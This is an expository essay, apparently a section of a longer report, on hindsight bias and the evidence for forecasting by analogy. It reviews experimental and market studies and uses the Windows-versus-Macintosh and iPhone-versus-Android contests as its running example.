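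*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) treats using an outcome to plan what to do next as learning, and using it to judge what someone should have known earlier as bias. By this test, Fischhoff's first experiment is ambiguous, because a student who believes that the British won can reasonably infer that they were stronger than the description suggested. The Nixon study is better evidence of bias, because news from Beijing could not change the estimate a student had already written down.

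Learning and hindsight bias can occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier experiments by Groß and colleagues, in which people estimated the populations of countries and then learned some of the true figures. Their memories of their earlier estimates shifted towards the truth, even for countries whose figures they had not seen, and their estimates for new countries improved. By the same process, an analyst who studied the phone market might forecast the next market better and still overrate their earlier forecasts.

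### The size of the effect

Researchers usually report the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Two reviews have pooled the published research. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies, and *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95.

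Two teams have also repeated Fischhoff's experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found a clear effect among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect when it combined all the comparisons.

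| Source | *d* | Uninformed people whose estimate is below the average informed person's |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| Seda and colleagues | 0.12 | 55% |
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | about 0.35 | 64% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 0.39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.60 | 73% |

The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications, includes another failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to that of the Brazilian study that they may be the same study.

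Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what market forecasters judge. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the overall effect small. They calculated that it might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the conditions. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real, but too modest to explain a bad forecast by itself.

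### How one outcome comes to look like a law

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. People may misremember what they predicted (*memory distortion*), believe that events could not have ended differently (*inevitability*), or believe that they personally saw the outcome coming (*foreseeability*). Inevitability matters most for precedents, because someone who had no opinion about PCs in 1985 has no forecast to misremember but can still believe that Windows was bound to win.

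This belief becomes stronger when people have a good causal story. A surprising outcome can also strengthen it if people manage to explain the surprise. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future depends on many interacting causes, but settle on one or a few when they look back from a known outcome. They then tend to stop looking for other explanations. "The open platform beat the closed one" is an explanation of this kind. Once people treat openness as the cause of Windows' success, they can easily expect it to have the same effect in any other market.

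A precedent can't justify more confidence than was warranted before its outcome was known. Suppose that in the mid-1980s the Macintosh had a 60% chance of ending up with a small share of the PC market. The chance would also be 60% in an identical market, and the phone market was far from identical. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds a forecaster assigns to it, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the forecaster starts from 75% instead of 60%.

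That is a serious error, but a probability of 75% is still not certainty. Only about 2% of Fischhoff's informed students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%. People who spoke of Windows' victory as a rule for all platforms must have had further reasons for their confidence, such as a theory of network effects or a habit of explaining events by a single cause.

People also misremember when they became confident. Fessel, Epstude and Roese had volunteers repeatedly estimate the probability of an outcome as they watched events unfold. Afterwards the volunteers remembered the pattern of their estimates well but placed each rise in confidence too early. In one experiment the sequence lasted less than a minute. If the same thing happens over years, someone who was convinced by 2014 sales figures that the iPhone was safe could remember having been sure in 2011.

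### Investors, founders and industry analysts

Hindsight bias can make a market look less risky than it is. Suppose an investor expects a share price of $100, sees it reach $120 and then remembers having expected $115. The surprise shrinks from $20 to $5, so the investor will expect smaller movements in future. Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, modelled this process and found the predicted effect among 66 students at Mannheim University. They also tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased ones performed worse, even after accounting for experience and overconfidence. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the poor performance.

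Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, studied people trying to start a business. The founders estimated their chances of success during the attempt. When those who had given up recalled their estimates, they remembered lower chances than they had stated. Cassar and Craig warn that such founders may be too optimistic again next time, because they have forgotten how optimistic they were before.

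Roese and Vohs also describe a betting experiment that comes closer to forecasting from a precedent. Researchers induced hindsight bias about horse races in participants, who then became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. But none of these studies tested whether an exaggerated view of one technology market makes people worse at forecasting another.

Industry analysts differ from the people in most of these experiments. Fischhoff chose events that his students were unlikely to know about, and each questionnaire took them less than half an hour. An analyst follows a market for years, publishes forecasts that clients can check, and has a commercial reason to appear farsighted. Laboratory tasks cannot show whether these conditions make the bias larger or smaller, or whether analysts who claim to have foreseen the iPhone's success are misremembering or promoting their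 services.

The closest description of professional forecasters is in a text on how intelligence analysts think, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. According to the text, analysts rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following. This is an impression from inside the profession, not a measurement.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that experts were less biased, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no such relation. Roese and Vohs think whether expertise helps depends on feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right and can correct themselves, whereas stockbrokers and political experts get less feedback, and it is harder to interpret. Platform forecasters get even less, because by Evans's count a platform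 shift comes only once every ten to fifteen years.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025), a review of the field he had started, he concluded that warnings have no discernible effect. He thought that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better.

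One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask people how a different outcome could have happened. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then learned which diagnosis was correct. Physicians who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

Trying to think of many alternative outcomes can strengthen hindsight bias. People can easily think of two ways events could have gone differently but find it hard to think of ten, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives.

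One method of reducing hindsight bias has been called consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Their comparison pooled all kinds of remedies, so it may have missed the effect of those that worked. Forecasters who use the method can expect a modest improvement at best.

A written record solves part of the problem, but only if people consult it. The students in the Nixon study had all written down their forecasts, but had to recall them from memory. Their errors went in the same direction about as often as those of classmates who had made no forecast and were asked afterwards what they would have predicted. Making a forecast therefore did little to protect their memories.

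Even an accurate record may not change how predictable an outcome feels. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had formally registered their predictions before collecting data, but registration was unrelated to how expected the researchers later said their results were. Either registration does not prevent hindsight bias, or these researchers had little of it. Blank and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and think psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is.

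### Windows was not certain to win, and the iPhone was not always safe

Forecasters in 2011 could have asked how the PC market might have ended differently. Microsoft released the first version of Windows in 1985, but Windows did not sell very well until version 3.0 in 1990. In the meantime, Microsoft and IBM were developing another system, OS/2, to succeed DOS. If OS/2 had succeeded, Windows might have mattered little. But the Macintosh would still have faced a system that ran on many manufacturers' machines, so most of the precedent would still hold.

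A different result in court would have weakened the usual lesson about open and closed platforms. In 1988 Apple sued Microsoft for copying the Macintosh's interface. Apple lost, largely because it had signed a contract in 1985 that licensed many of the disputed features to Microsoft. With a narrower contract, Apple might have delayed Windows or forced Microsoft to redesign it. That lesson therefore depended partly on the wording of a contract, which had nothing to do with openness to manufacturers.

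The same exercise applies to the belief that the iPhone was always safe. Apple could have continued to limit outside developers to web apps, as it did in 2007, and the iPhone would then have lacked the native apps that made many people want one. Mobile operators could have stopped subsidizing expensive handsets in 2010, when many buyers did not yet own a smartphone and would have seen the full difference in price between an iPhone and a cheaper phone. Either change might have left the iPhone with too few customers to keep developers interested.

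Records from the time contradict two stories people now tell, that the iPhone never seemed to be in danger and that everyone expected it to collapse. Wilson and Evans, who were well informed, still thought in 2013 that Apple might lose its developers. But IDC and Gartner had forecast in 2011 that the iPhone would roughly keep its market share.

A good explanation of an outcome can strengthen hindsight bias. Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin showed why the most popular apps stayed on both Android and the iPhone, which makes it easy to understand why both platforms survived. Someone who has read their account is therefore likely to overestimate how clear the outcome was in 2010, before the data had been collected.

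### Famous failures are a biased sample

People who write about bad forecasts usually choose ones they already know failed, such as Blodget's "dead in water" article. These examples can show how a forecast went wrong, but not how often similar forecasts fail. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts based on historical comparisons come true. If writers later retell half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about 20 failures and 3 successes. The method will seem to fail 87% of the time, although the actual failure rate was 40%.

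Fischhoff and Beyth avoided this problem by choosing all 15 outcomes of each trip in advance and counting every answer. The students' original forecasts were generally quite accurate, although events they thought unlikely happened more often than they had predicted. A list of only their worst predictions would have made them look much less accurate.

A study of technology forecasts could follow the same rule. For example, a researcher could collect every numerical forecast of smartphone market shares published in the first half of 2011 before checking any of them, then score them all. The rule should apply to admired forecasts too. Evans's essay of December 2010 looks impressive partly because the phone market developed much as he expected. To judge his method, one would also have to find the equally careful essays from that time that turned out to be wrong.

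## Tests of forecasting by analogy

To test forecasting by analogy, researchers have fixed the questions first and then scored every answer, as a fair study of smartphone forecasts would. Their tests cover strikes, takeovers, sales of electronic goods, investments and films. None covers a contest between platforms, so the results are only indirect evidence about comparisons such as the one between Android and Windows.

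### Eight real conflicts

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies stop looking once they find one case that supports their forecast. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposed and tested a procedure to prevent this. The working-paper version (Green and Armstrong, 2004) sets out the procedure in five steps.

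1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes it could have.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each case and the new one, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and marks the outcome on the list that is closest to how the case ended.
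5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had ended most like the third outcome on the list, in which the bid succeeds at about the price first offered, so that outcome became the forecast under the rule.

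Green and Armstrong described eight real conflicts in no more than two pages each, disguising any that experts might have recognized, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. They recruited experts by email and asked some to predict the outcomes in any way they liked and others to use the procedure.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Unaided experts (forecasts) | Structured analogies (forecasts) |
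|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee whose job was downgraded | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| New way of selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
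| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Unaided experts' forecasts of conflicts were right 32% of the time, hardly better than guessing. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, reports a companion study in which undergraduates scored 29% on the same conflicts. Experts with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less. Experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and their low-confidence forecasts 41%.

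Structured analogies raised accuracy to 46% and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But most of the gain comes from two conflicts, the athletes' pay demand and the dispute over the dam. Without them, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to 5.

Part of the benefit seems to come from the rule. Green and Armstrong also asked the experts who had used the procedure for their own predictions, and these were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues took longer and did not improve accuracy.

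### Experts who knew several cases

Experts who could think of only one similar case were right in 38% of their forecasts, compared with 56% for those who could think of two or more. Forecasts were also more accurate when they drew on cases that the experts or people close to them had lived through (49%) than on cases they had only read or heard about (37%). Experts who had at least two cases and direct experience of the most similar one were right 60% of the time.

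The 60% figure rests on only 23 forecasts, about three for each conflict, so changing one forecast from right to wrong would lower the average by about four points. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random, and they could not have randomly assigned how many similar conflicts each expert remembered. Experts who remember several relevant cases may know more about such conflicts and might have forecast better by any method.

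The same problem affects the main comparison, though less severely. Everyone in the structured-analogies column could think of at least one similar case, because Green and Armstrong moved the 44 forecasts by experts who could think of none into the unaided column. Those 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so moving them did not create the method's advantage.

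### Conflicts and markets

Three of the eight conflicts were commercial decisions: the takeover bid, the investment in new plants and the plan to sell appliances in supermarkets. Forecasts using structured analogies averaged 32% accuracy on these three, compared with 25% for unaided experts and about 30% for guessing. This result is weak evidence against the method because it rests on only 32 forecasts, but it gives no reason to expect 46% or 60% accuracy in business forecasting.

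Forecasting a market also differs from forecasting these conflicts. In each conflict a few people made a decision, and the forecaster chose it from a short list of outcomes that included the right answer but did not specify timing. The outcome of the smartphone market depended on hundreds of millions of buyers over many years, and a phone maker planning its factories needed numbers and dates.

The rule for choosing among cases could also have led an expert to repeat the mistake of 2011. Suppose the expert had rated the contest between Windows and the Macintosh 9 out of 10 for similarity to the phone market, and the iPod's long success 6 out of 10. Under the rule, the expert would have discarded the iPod and predicted that the iPhone would lose. The procedure would have helped only if writing down the differences, such as who bought the devices, had led the expert to lower the rating for Windows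 and the Macintosh.

Before their own test, Green and Armstrong searched for earlier evidence and found little. In one marketing study, researchers used a structured method of drawing on past cases to forecast sales of two products during promotions. The method's forecasts were no more accurate than an experienced buyer's.

### Irrelevant resemblances

People can choose a precedent for reasons unrelated to how the new case will develop. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of the experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave imaginary college players higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

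In the third experiment, 42 political science students advised on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes the versions they read. In one, which recalled the years before the Second World War, the president came from New York (like Franklin Roosevelt), refugees fled in boxcars, and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, which recalled Vietnam, the president came from Texas (like Lyndon Johnson), refugees fled in small boats, and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the first version were more likely to recommend force.

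Gilovich then asked the students how similar the crisis was to the Second World War and to Vietnam. The two groups gave the same answers, so they seem not to have noticed the influence. A precedent can therefore affect a judgment without being rated as more similar, which is a problem for any method that relies on similarity ratings. Asking people to list the similarities might work better, because few would give the fact that both presidents came from Texas as a reason for staying out of a war.

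The effect on forecasts of real events may be much smaller. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four experiments with current political events. In the first two, participants read that the Second World War came either from treating Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or from appeasing it at Munich in 1938. They then predicted how Iran would behave after reading an article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory.

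The 132 Belgian students in the first experiment mostly followed the lesson they had read. On a scale from −100 to 100, those who had read about Versailles rated Iran's likely behavior at −12 if the United States was uncompromising and +8 if it was conciliatory. Among the 392 British adults in the second experiment, those who had read about Munich expected better behavior after a conciliatory policy, the opposite of Munich's supposed lesson. Across all four experiments the effect was small (*d* = 0.08), about a fifth of the average that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. It was 0.24 for people who knew less than average about the current situation, so a famous precedent may influence people most when they know little about the new case.

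A close precedent can also mislead professionals who rely on it before its outcome is clear. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a Welsh port it considered the most similar. Two researchers objected in 1986 that the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

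*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews research on forecasting how quickly people will adopt a product that is not yet on sale. It reports that forecasters tend to base analogies on earlier products that are recent or easy to remember. The first choice can keep influencing a forecast even after someone suggests a better one.

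### Sales of new electronics

In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) also ran one of the few large tests of analogies in a product market. They used American sales records to forecast sales of 21 products launched after 1995, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The analogies were 23 earlier products, such as color televisions, fax machines and cellular phones. For each earlier product, they used sales up to 1995 to estimate the two numbers that set the speed of adoption in the Bass model. They then applied those numbers to the new products and compared the forecasts with 210 annual sales figures.

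The researchers chose the earlier products in several ways. They picked some at random and chose others by scoring each pair of products on 13 features, including whether they were portable, whether they provided entertainment, and how many days an average person had to work to buy one. They also used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how such features had affected how quickly people adopted earlier products. Finally, they tried two sets of average values from published research.

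The table gives the average error, the difference between forecast and actual sales in a year, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales. For a product that sells ten million units in an average year, an error of 50% means the forecast misses by an average of five million units a year.

| Source of the adoption speed | Error, all 21 products | Error, smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14% | 2% |
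| The best single analogy, known only afterwards | 30% | 45% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69% | 68% |
| The most similar earlier product | 65% | 67% |
| The three most similar, weighted | 59% | 29% |
| The five most similar | 53% | 48% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53% | 60% |
| Regression on product features | 54% | 29% |
| Published averages, first set | 103% | 64% |
| Published averages, second set | 69% | 89% |

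Forecasts based on several products were better than forecasts based on one. When Goodwin and colleagues chose products at random, most of the improvement came from the first five or six. A single product can have an unusual sales history for reasons that won't recur, and averaging several products reduces the effect of any one.

Choosing by similarity helped much less. Forecasts based on the most similar product had an average error of 65%, not significantly better than the 69% from a random choice. There was also no strong evidence that using the three or five most similar products worked better than using three or five random ones. The researchers had considered 13 features and settled their disagreements in discussion, which is more care than most people take when they compare products. They suggest that irrelevant features may have hidden the effect of relevant ones, because their method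 weighted all features equally.

Forecasting from three earlier products gave an error of only 29% for smartphones, lower than the best single analogy, but 269% for personal video recorders. Nobody could have known in advance which product the method would suit. The smartphone figures also stop in 2009, before most of the market's growth.

All these errors would probably have been larger in a real forecast. Goodwin and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knew the size of each market, which they estimated from the new product's actual sales. Early sales are a poor guide to market size, and their 2014 review says that earlier products are unlikely to provide it either. Even with this help, the better methods had errors of around 50%. Two surveys they cite found similar errors in companies' forecasts for new products, but those companies had to estimate the size of the market themselves.

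The errors arose partly because the past products were out of date. Imitation had a stronger effect on sales after 1995 than before, perhaps because prices fell faster or because people shared opinions online. A forecaster in 1995 could not have measured this change. More recent products would have been closer to current conditions, but their shorter sales records would have made the estimates less reliable.

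Goodwin and colleagues examined published estimates for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After they allowed for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant difference in adoption speed between the groups. A new product's category, such as consumer electronics, may therefore be little help in predicting how fast it will spread. Their own sample of earlier products excluded those with fewer than five years of sales figures, which probably left out some failures.

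In the 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues complain that researchers propose many methods but seldom test them properly. When the satellite broadcaster DirecTV forecast its subscriptions, managers expected growth to look more like that of cable television in the 1980s than color television in the 1960s. The forecast did well, but the evidence for this was only five observations. Forecasts also rarely included a range of likely values, which a company needs when errors of 50% are normal.

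The review advises against forecasting the adoption of radical innovations by analogy, because there may be no earlier product with a similar sales pattern. A new kind of computing platform could well be such an innovation, and people are especially likely to look for precedents when one appears.

### One recalled case or a set of cases

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested whether a wider set of cases improves business forecasts. Their first study examined investments by private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit. Forecasts based on a reference class did better than those based on a few cases the decision maker already knew.

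McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group first forecast the return on a current investment by going through its steps and milestones, and their median forecast was about 50% a year. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. Making this comparison leads people to consider what happened to other investors who also had plans, rather than imagine their own plan going well.

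Green and Armstrong retell a similar experience that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had while helping to design a school course in Israel. Members of the team expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced member about similar teams, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known about the other teams when his own team made its estimates, but had not used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

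This is one story, and people retell it because the forecast based on past cases proved right. An experiment with 123 people also supports using past cases. Most participants underestimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought about similar tasks were less optimistic, and about twice as many of them finished within their own estimate.

Lovallo and colleagues' second study used film revenues to test *similarity-based forecasting*, which weights each past case by its similarity to the new one. This method produced better forecasts than regression. For example, if three earlier films earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and their similarity ratings are 8, 4 and 2, the forecast is (8 × 100 + 4 × 40 + 2 × 20) / 14, or about $71 million. Using only the most similar film would give $100 million, and a simple average would give about $53 million.

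Choosing similar products as analogies therefore improved forecasts for films, though it had hardly done so for electronics. Studios release many films every year and sell them in much the same way, so a forecaster has many close matches to choose from. Goodwin and colleagues had 23 products launched over four decades. Someone comparing computing platforms has even fewer cases, and they differ more from one another.

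Green and Armstrong's results seem to contradict the advice to combine cases. Their experts did better when they could think of several cases, but the forecasting rule used only the one with the highest rating. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 rated cases, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. One explanation is that listing several cases gives an expert a better chance of finding a good one, but including the weaker cases in the forecast makes it less accurate.

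The type of forecast also matters. Sales figures can be averaged, so one product's unusually high sales can offset another's unusually low sales. A strike and a settlement cannot be averaged, and Green and Armstrong scored each forecast as right or wrong. If two of three similar disputes ended in a strike, a forecaster could instead estimate the probability of a strike at about 67%. A forecaster who needs probabilities would therefore lose useful information by keeping only the closest case and ignoring those that ended differently.

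### Borrowing a strategy from another industry

Managers also use analogies to decide what to do. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin mention Charles Lazarus, who modeled the toy chain Toys “R” Us on supermarkets, and Thomas Stemberg, who founded Staples after asking whether he could create a Toys “R” Us for office supplies. These are remembered successes, so they don't show how often such borrowing works. Gavetti and colleagues therefore built a computer simulation that let them vary the quality of the analogy.

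In the basic version, a firm entering a new industry makes nine yes-or-no choices, which gives 512 possible strategies. The choices are grouped into three broad policies, such as pricing or manufacturing. The value of one choice can depend on others, so a firm cannot always find the best strategy by improving one choice at a time. Every industry has four visible features. Only three of them affect which strategies work, and managers don't know which three.

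Gavetti and colleagues ran a simulation on 1,000 sets of industries. In it, a firm that uses analogy looks for a familiar industry that matches the new one on the features its managers consider important. The firm copies the broad policies that worked there, fills in the details at random, and then tries to improve them one at a time. A firm without an analogy starts from a random strategy.

Firms whose managers paid attention to the three relevant features did best. If firms had to keep their initial policies, even managers who looked only at the irrelevant feature did better than those who started at random. An industry chosen for a bad reason can still happen to resemble the new one in ways that matter.

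This advantage disappeared when firms without an analogy could change their policies freely. These firms typically did better than firms that kept to the policies suggested by a poor analogy. Firms with very good analogies did no worse by keeping to their original policies. Since managers seldom know how good their analogy is, they have reason to treat it as a starting point and to drop it when results are poor.

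Managers performed steadily better as they knew more industries, but knowing each one in more detail soon stopped helping. Those who had examined a quarter of the detailed strategies in each familiar industry did about as well as those who had examined all of them. This suggests that a forecaster may benefit more from knowing ten technology markets roughly than from knowing Windows and the Macintosh thoroughly. Green and Armstrong found that direct experience improved forecasts, but this is only weak evidence to the contrary, because chance could produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

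Neither kind of knowledge helped much when managers paid attention to the wrong features. This can happen even when managers state their reasons, as it did at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its executives looked for markets that resembled natural gas and electricity, with features such as scattered customers, unclear prices and expensive distribution systems, and decided that internet capacity was one. But the technology was unproven, the telephone companies that dominated the market resented Enron, and capacity did not suit the standard contracts that had made gas easy to trade. The venture failed badly. Enron's executives had listed the similarities between the markets but left out the important differences, and Green and Armstrong's procedure requires both.

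The strategy researcher Moshe Farjoun disputed the simulation's main conclusion in *Strategy making, novelty and analogical reasoning* (2008). He argued that analogy is not necessarily better than the alternatives if one describes the firm's situation and those alternatives differently. Gavetti and colleagues did choose conditions for their basic version that made analogy especially powerful. They found that analogy helped most when the broad policies strongly affected one another and the details within each policy did not, and that its advantage was much smaller in other conditions.

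The simulation also assumes that the same strategies succeed in industries with the same relevant features. A forecaster comparing two real markets needs evidence that this is true of them.

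## What records of many markets add to a single precedent

Researchers have compiled the histories of dozens of markets. A forecaster can use them to check how often early leaders kept their position and how many firms usually survived, instead of assuming that the PC market was typical.

### How often the first company stayed ahead

In the 1980s most marketing researchers believed that the first company in a market, the pioneer, usually kept a large share of it. Much of their evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half led their markets.

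In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out that PIMS covered only businesses that still existed, so pioneers that had failed could not lower the average. Companies also classified themselves, and 52% said they were pioneers, including some that competed with each other in the same market.

Golder and Tellis instead relied on articles and books, preferring those written while each market was developing. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and had full data for 36 of those categories. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new category, and counted it as a failure if it had stopped selling there under its original brand name.

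| | Average market share | Share that led their market | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in PIMS | 29% | almost half | not covered |
| All pioneers, Golder and Tellis | 10% | 11% | 47% |
| Surviving pioneers only, Golder and Tellis | 19% | 21% | 0% |
| Early leaders, Golder and Tellis | 28% | 53% | 8% |

Leaving out the failures almost doubles the pioneers' average share, from 10% to 19%. This accounts for about half of the gap between the two sets of data. The rest probably comes from mistakes about who was first, because people tend to remember a successful company as the pioneer. 3M had been selling copying machines for nine years when Xerox, which many people think of as the first maker, entered the market. In 1967 a business magazine described Howard Johnson's, a chain of highway restaurants, as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description most people would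 now apply to McDonald's.

The true record of pioneers is probably worse than the full sample suggests. Golder and Tellis included some categories with famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders to see whether their result would hold there. In the 17 categories they chose without regard to either, 53% of pioneers failed and only one still led. All 50 categories were also well established, so the sample leaves out companies that pioneered products few people wanted.

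The last row of the table covers early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and did much better. In categories that began after the Second World War, 44% of them still led in 1990 and only 6% had failed.

Four of the categories are close to the usual precedents for phones. MITS sold the first personal computer, Ampex the first video recorder, Magnavox the first video game console and Panasonic the first personal stereo, and none of them led its market in 1990. But the iPhone wasn't the first smartphone, so these failures are weak evidence about its chances. They are more relevant to Nokia, Palm and RIM. Nokia's Symbian was also an early leader, and a forecaster who therefore gave it a 6% chance of failing would have been badly wrong.

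### Quality and changes of leader

*Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) examined why some firms did better than others, which Golder and Tellis did not measure. It compared two possible causes, network effects and product quality, in 19 markets for computer products and services, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two raters turned magazine reviews into quality scores from 2 to 10. The researchers measured a brand's network size by its market share over the previous three years.

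The leader changed at least once in 17 of the 19 markets, over an average of 9.3 years. The researchers also compared brands in pairs and found 34 cases where one overtook the other in market share. In 30 of them, the brand that moved ahead had recently overtaken its rival in quality or was already better. Microsoft's Excel, for example, passed the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993.

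Brands with larger networks gained share, but their networks usually only delayed a better rival. A brand's quality one year helped predict its market share the next, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that reviewers were simply praising whatever sold well.

Tellis and colleagues report that the average leader lasted only 3.8 years, a figure that makes these markets look more changeable than they were. For almost every market, their figure is the number of years of data divided by the number of leaders. Excel's time as leader therefore appears to end in 1998, when the data end. Windows stayed the leading PC operating system for decades after the data ended.

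The sample doesn't include the contest between Windows and the Macintosh, because Tellis and colleagues treated the two as separate markets. The only change of leader they recorded among PC operating systems was from DOS to Windows, both Microsoft products. *Quality May Not Win* (Ratchford, 2009) suggested that operating systems might be an exception to their finding. Network effects are probably strongest there, and DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the alternatives.

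Ratchford also noticed that the data have a gap like the one in PIMS. Some companies may have had a better product but never launched it because they thought the leader's network was too strong. The data include only companies that thought they had a chance, which makes network effects look easier to overcome than they are.

Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the study with data on American video games from 1995 to 2007. They too found that quality and network effects mattered, but the importance of each changed over the life of a console generation. A forecaster would therefore need to know how far a market had developed before applying the average result.

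These studies are a reason to doubt that Android's lead in users would by itself decide the phone market. They are less useful for predicting whether two platforms would survive, because Tellis and colleagues defined quality as features that every buyer wants more of, which leaves out differences in taste.

### How many firms survive

New industries often attract many firms and then go through a *shakeout*, in which most of them leave. Utterback and Suarez (1993) examined eight American industries that made assembled products and linked the shakeout to a *dominant design*, one way of building the product that wins out over the alternatives. AcaWiki's *Innovation, competition, and industry structure* describes the shakeout as coming after the dominant design emerges. By then, competition has shifted towards large-scale production, which favors bigger firms.

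In *Dominant Designs and The Survival of Firms*, Suarez and Utterback studied six industries and found that the arrival of a dominant design strongly affected firms' survival. In the disk-drive industry, firms that adopted the main elements of the dominant design were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored it. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* found that being first to make disk drives gave no advantage, and that the best time to enter was shortly before the dominant design emerged.

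*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) studies four American industries that had sharp shakeouts: cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. The United States had more than 250 car makers in about 1909, but by the late 1930s three companies made most of the country's cars. In *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, Klepper calls these industries extreme cases. His exception is lasers, where the number of makers kept rising for many years because different kinds of laser served separate uses. A company that was good at one kind could not easily drive out the makers of another.

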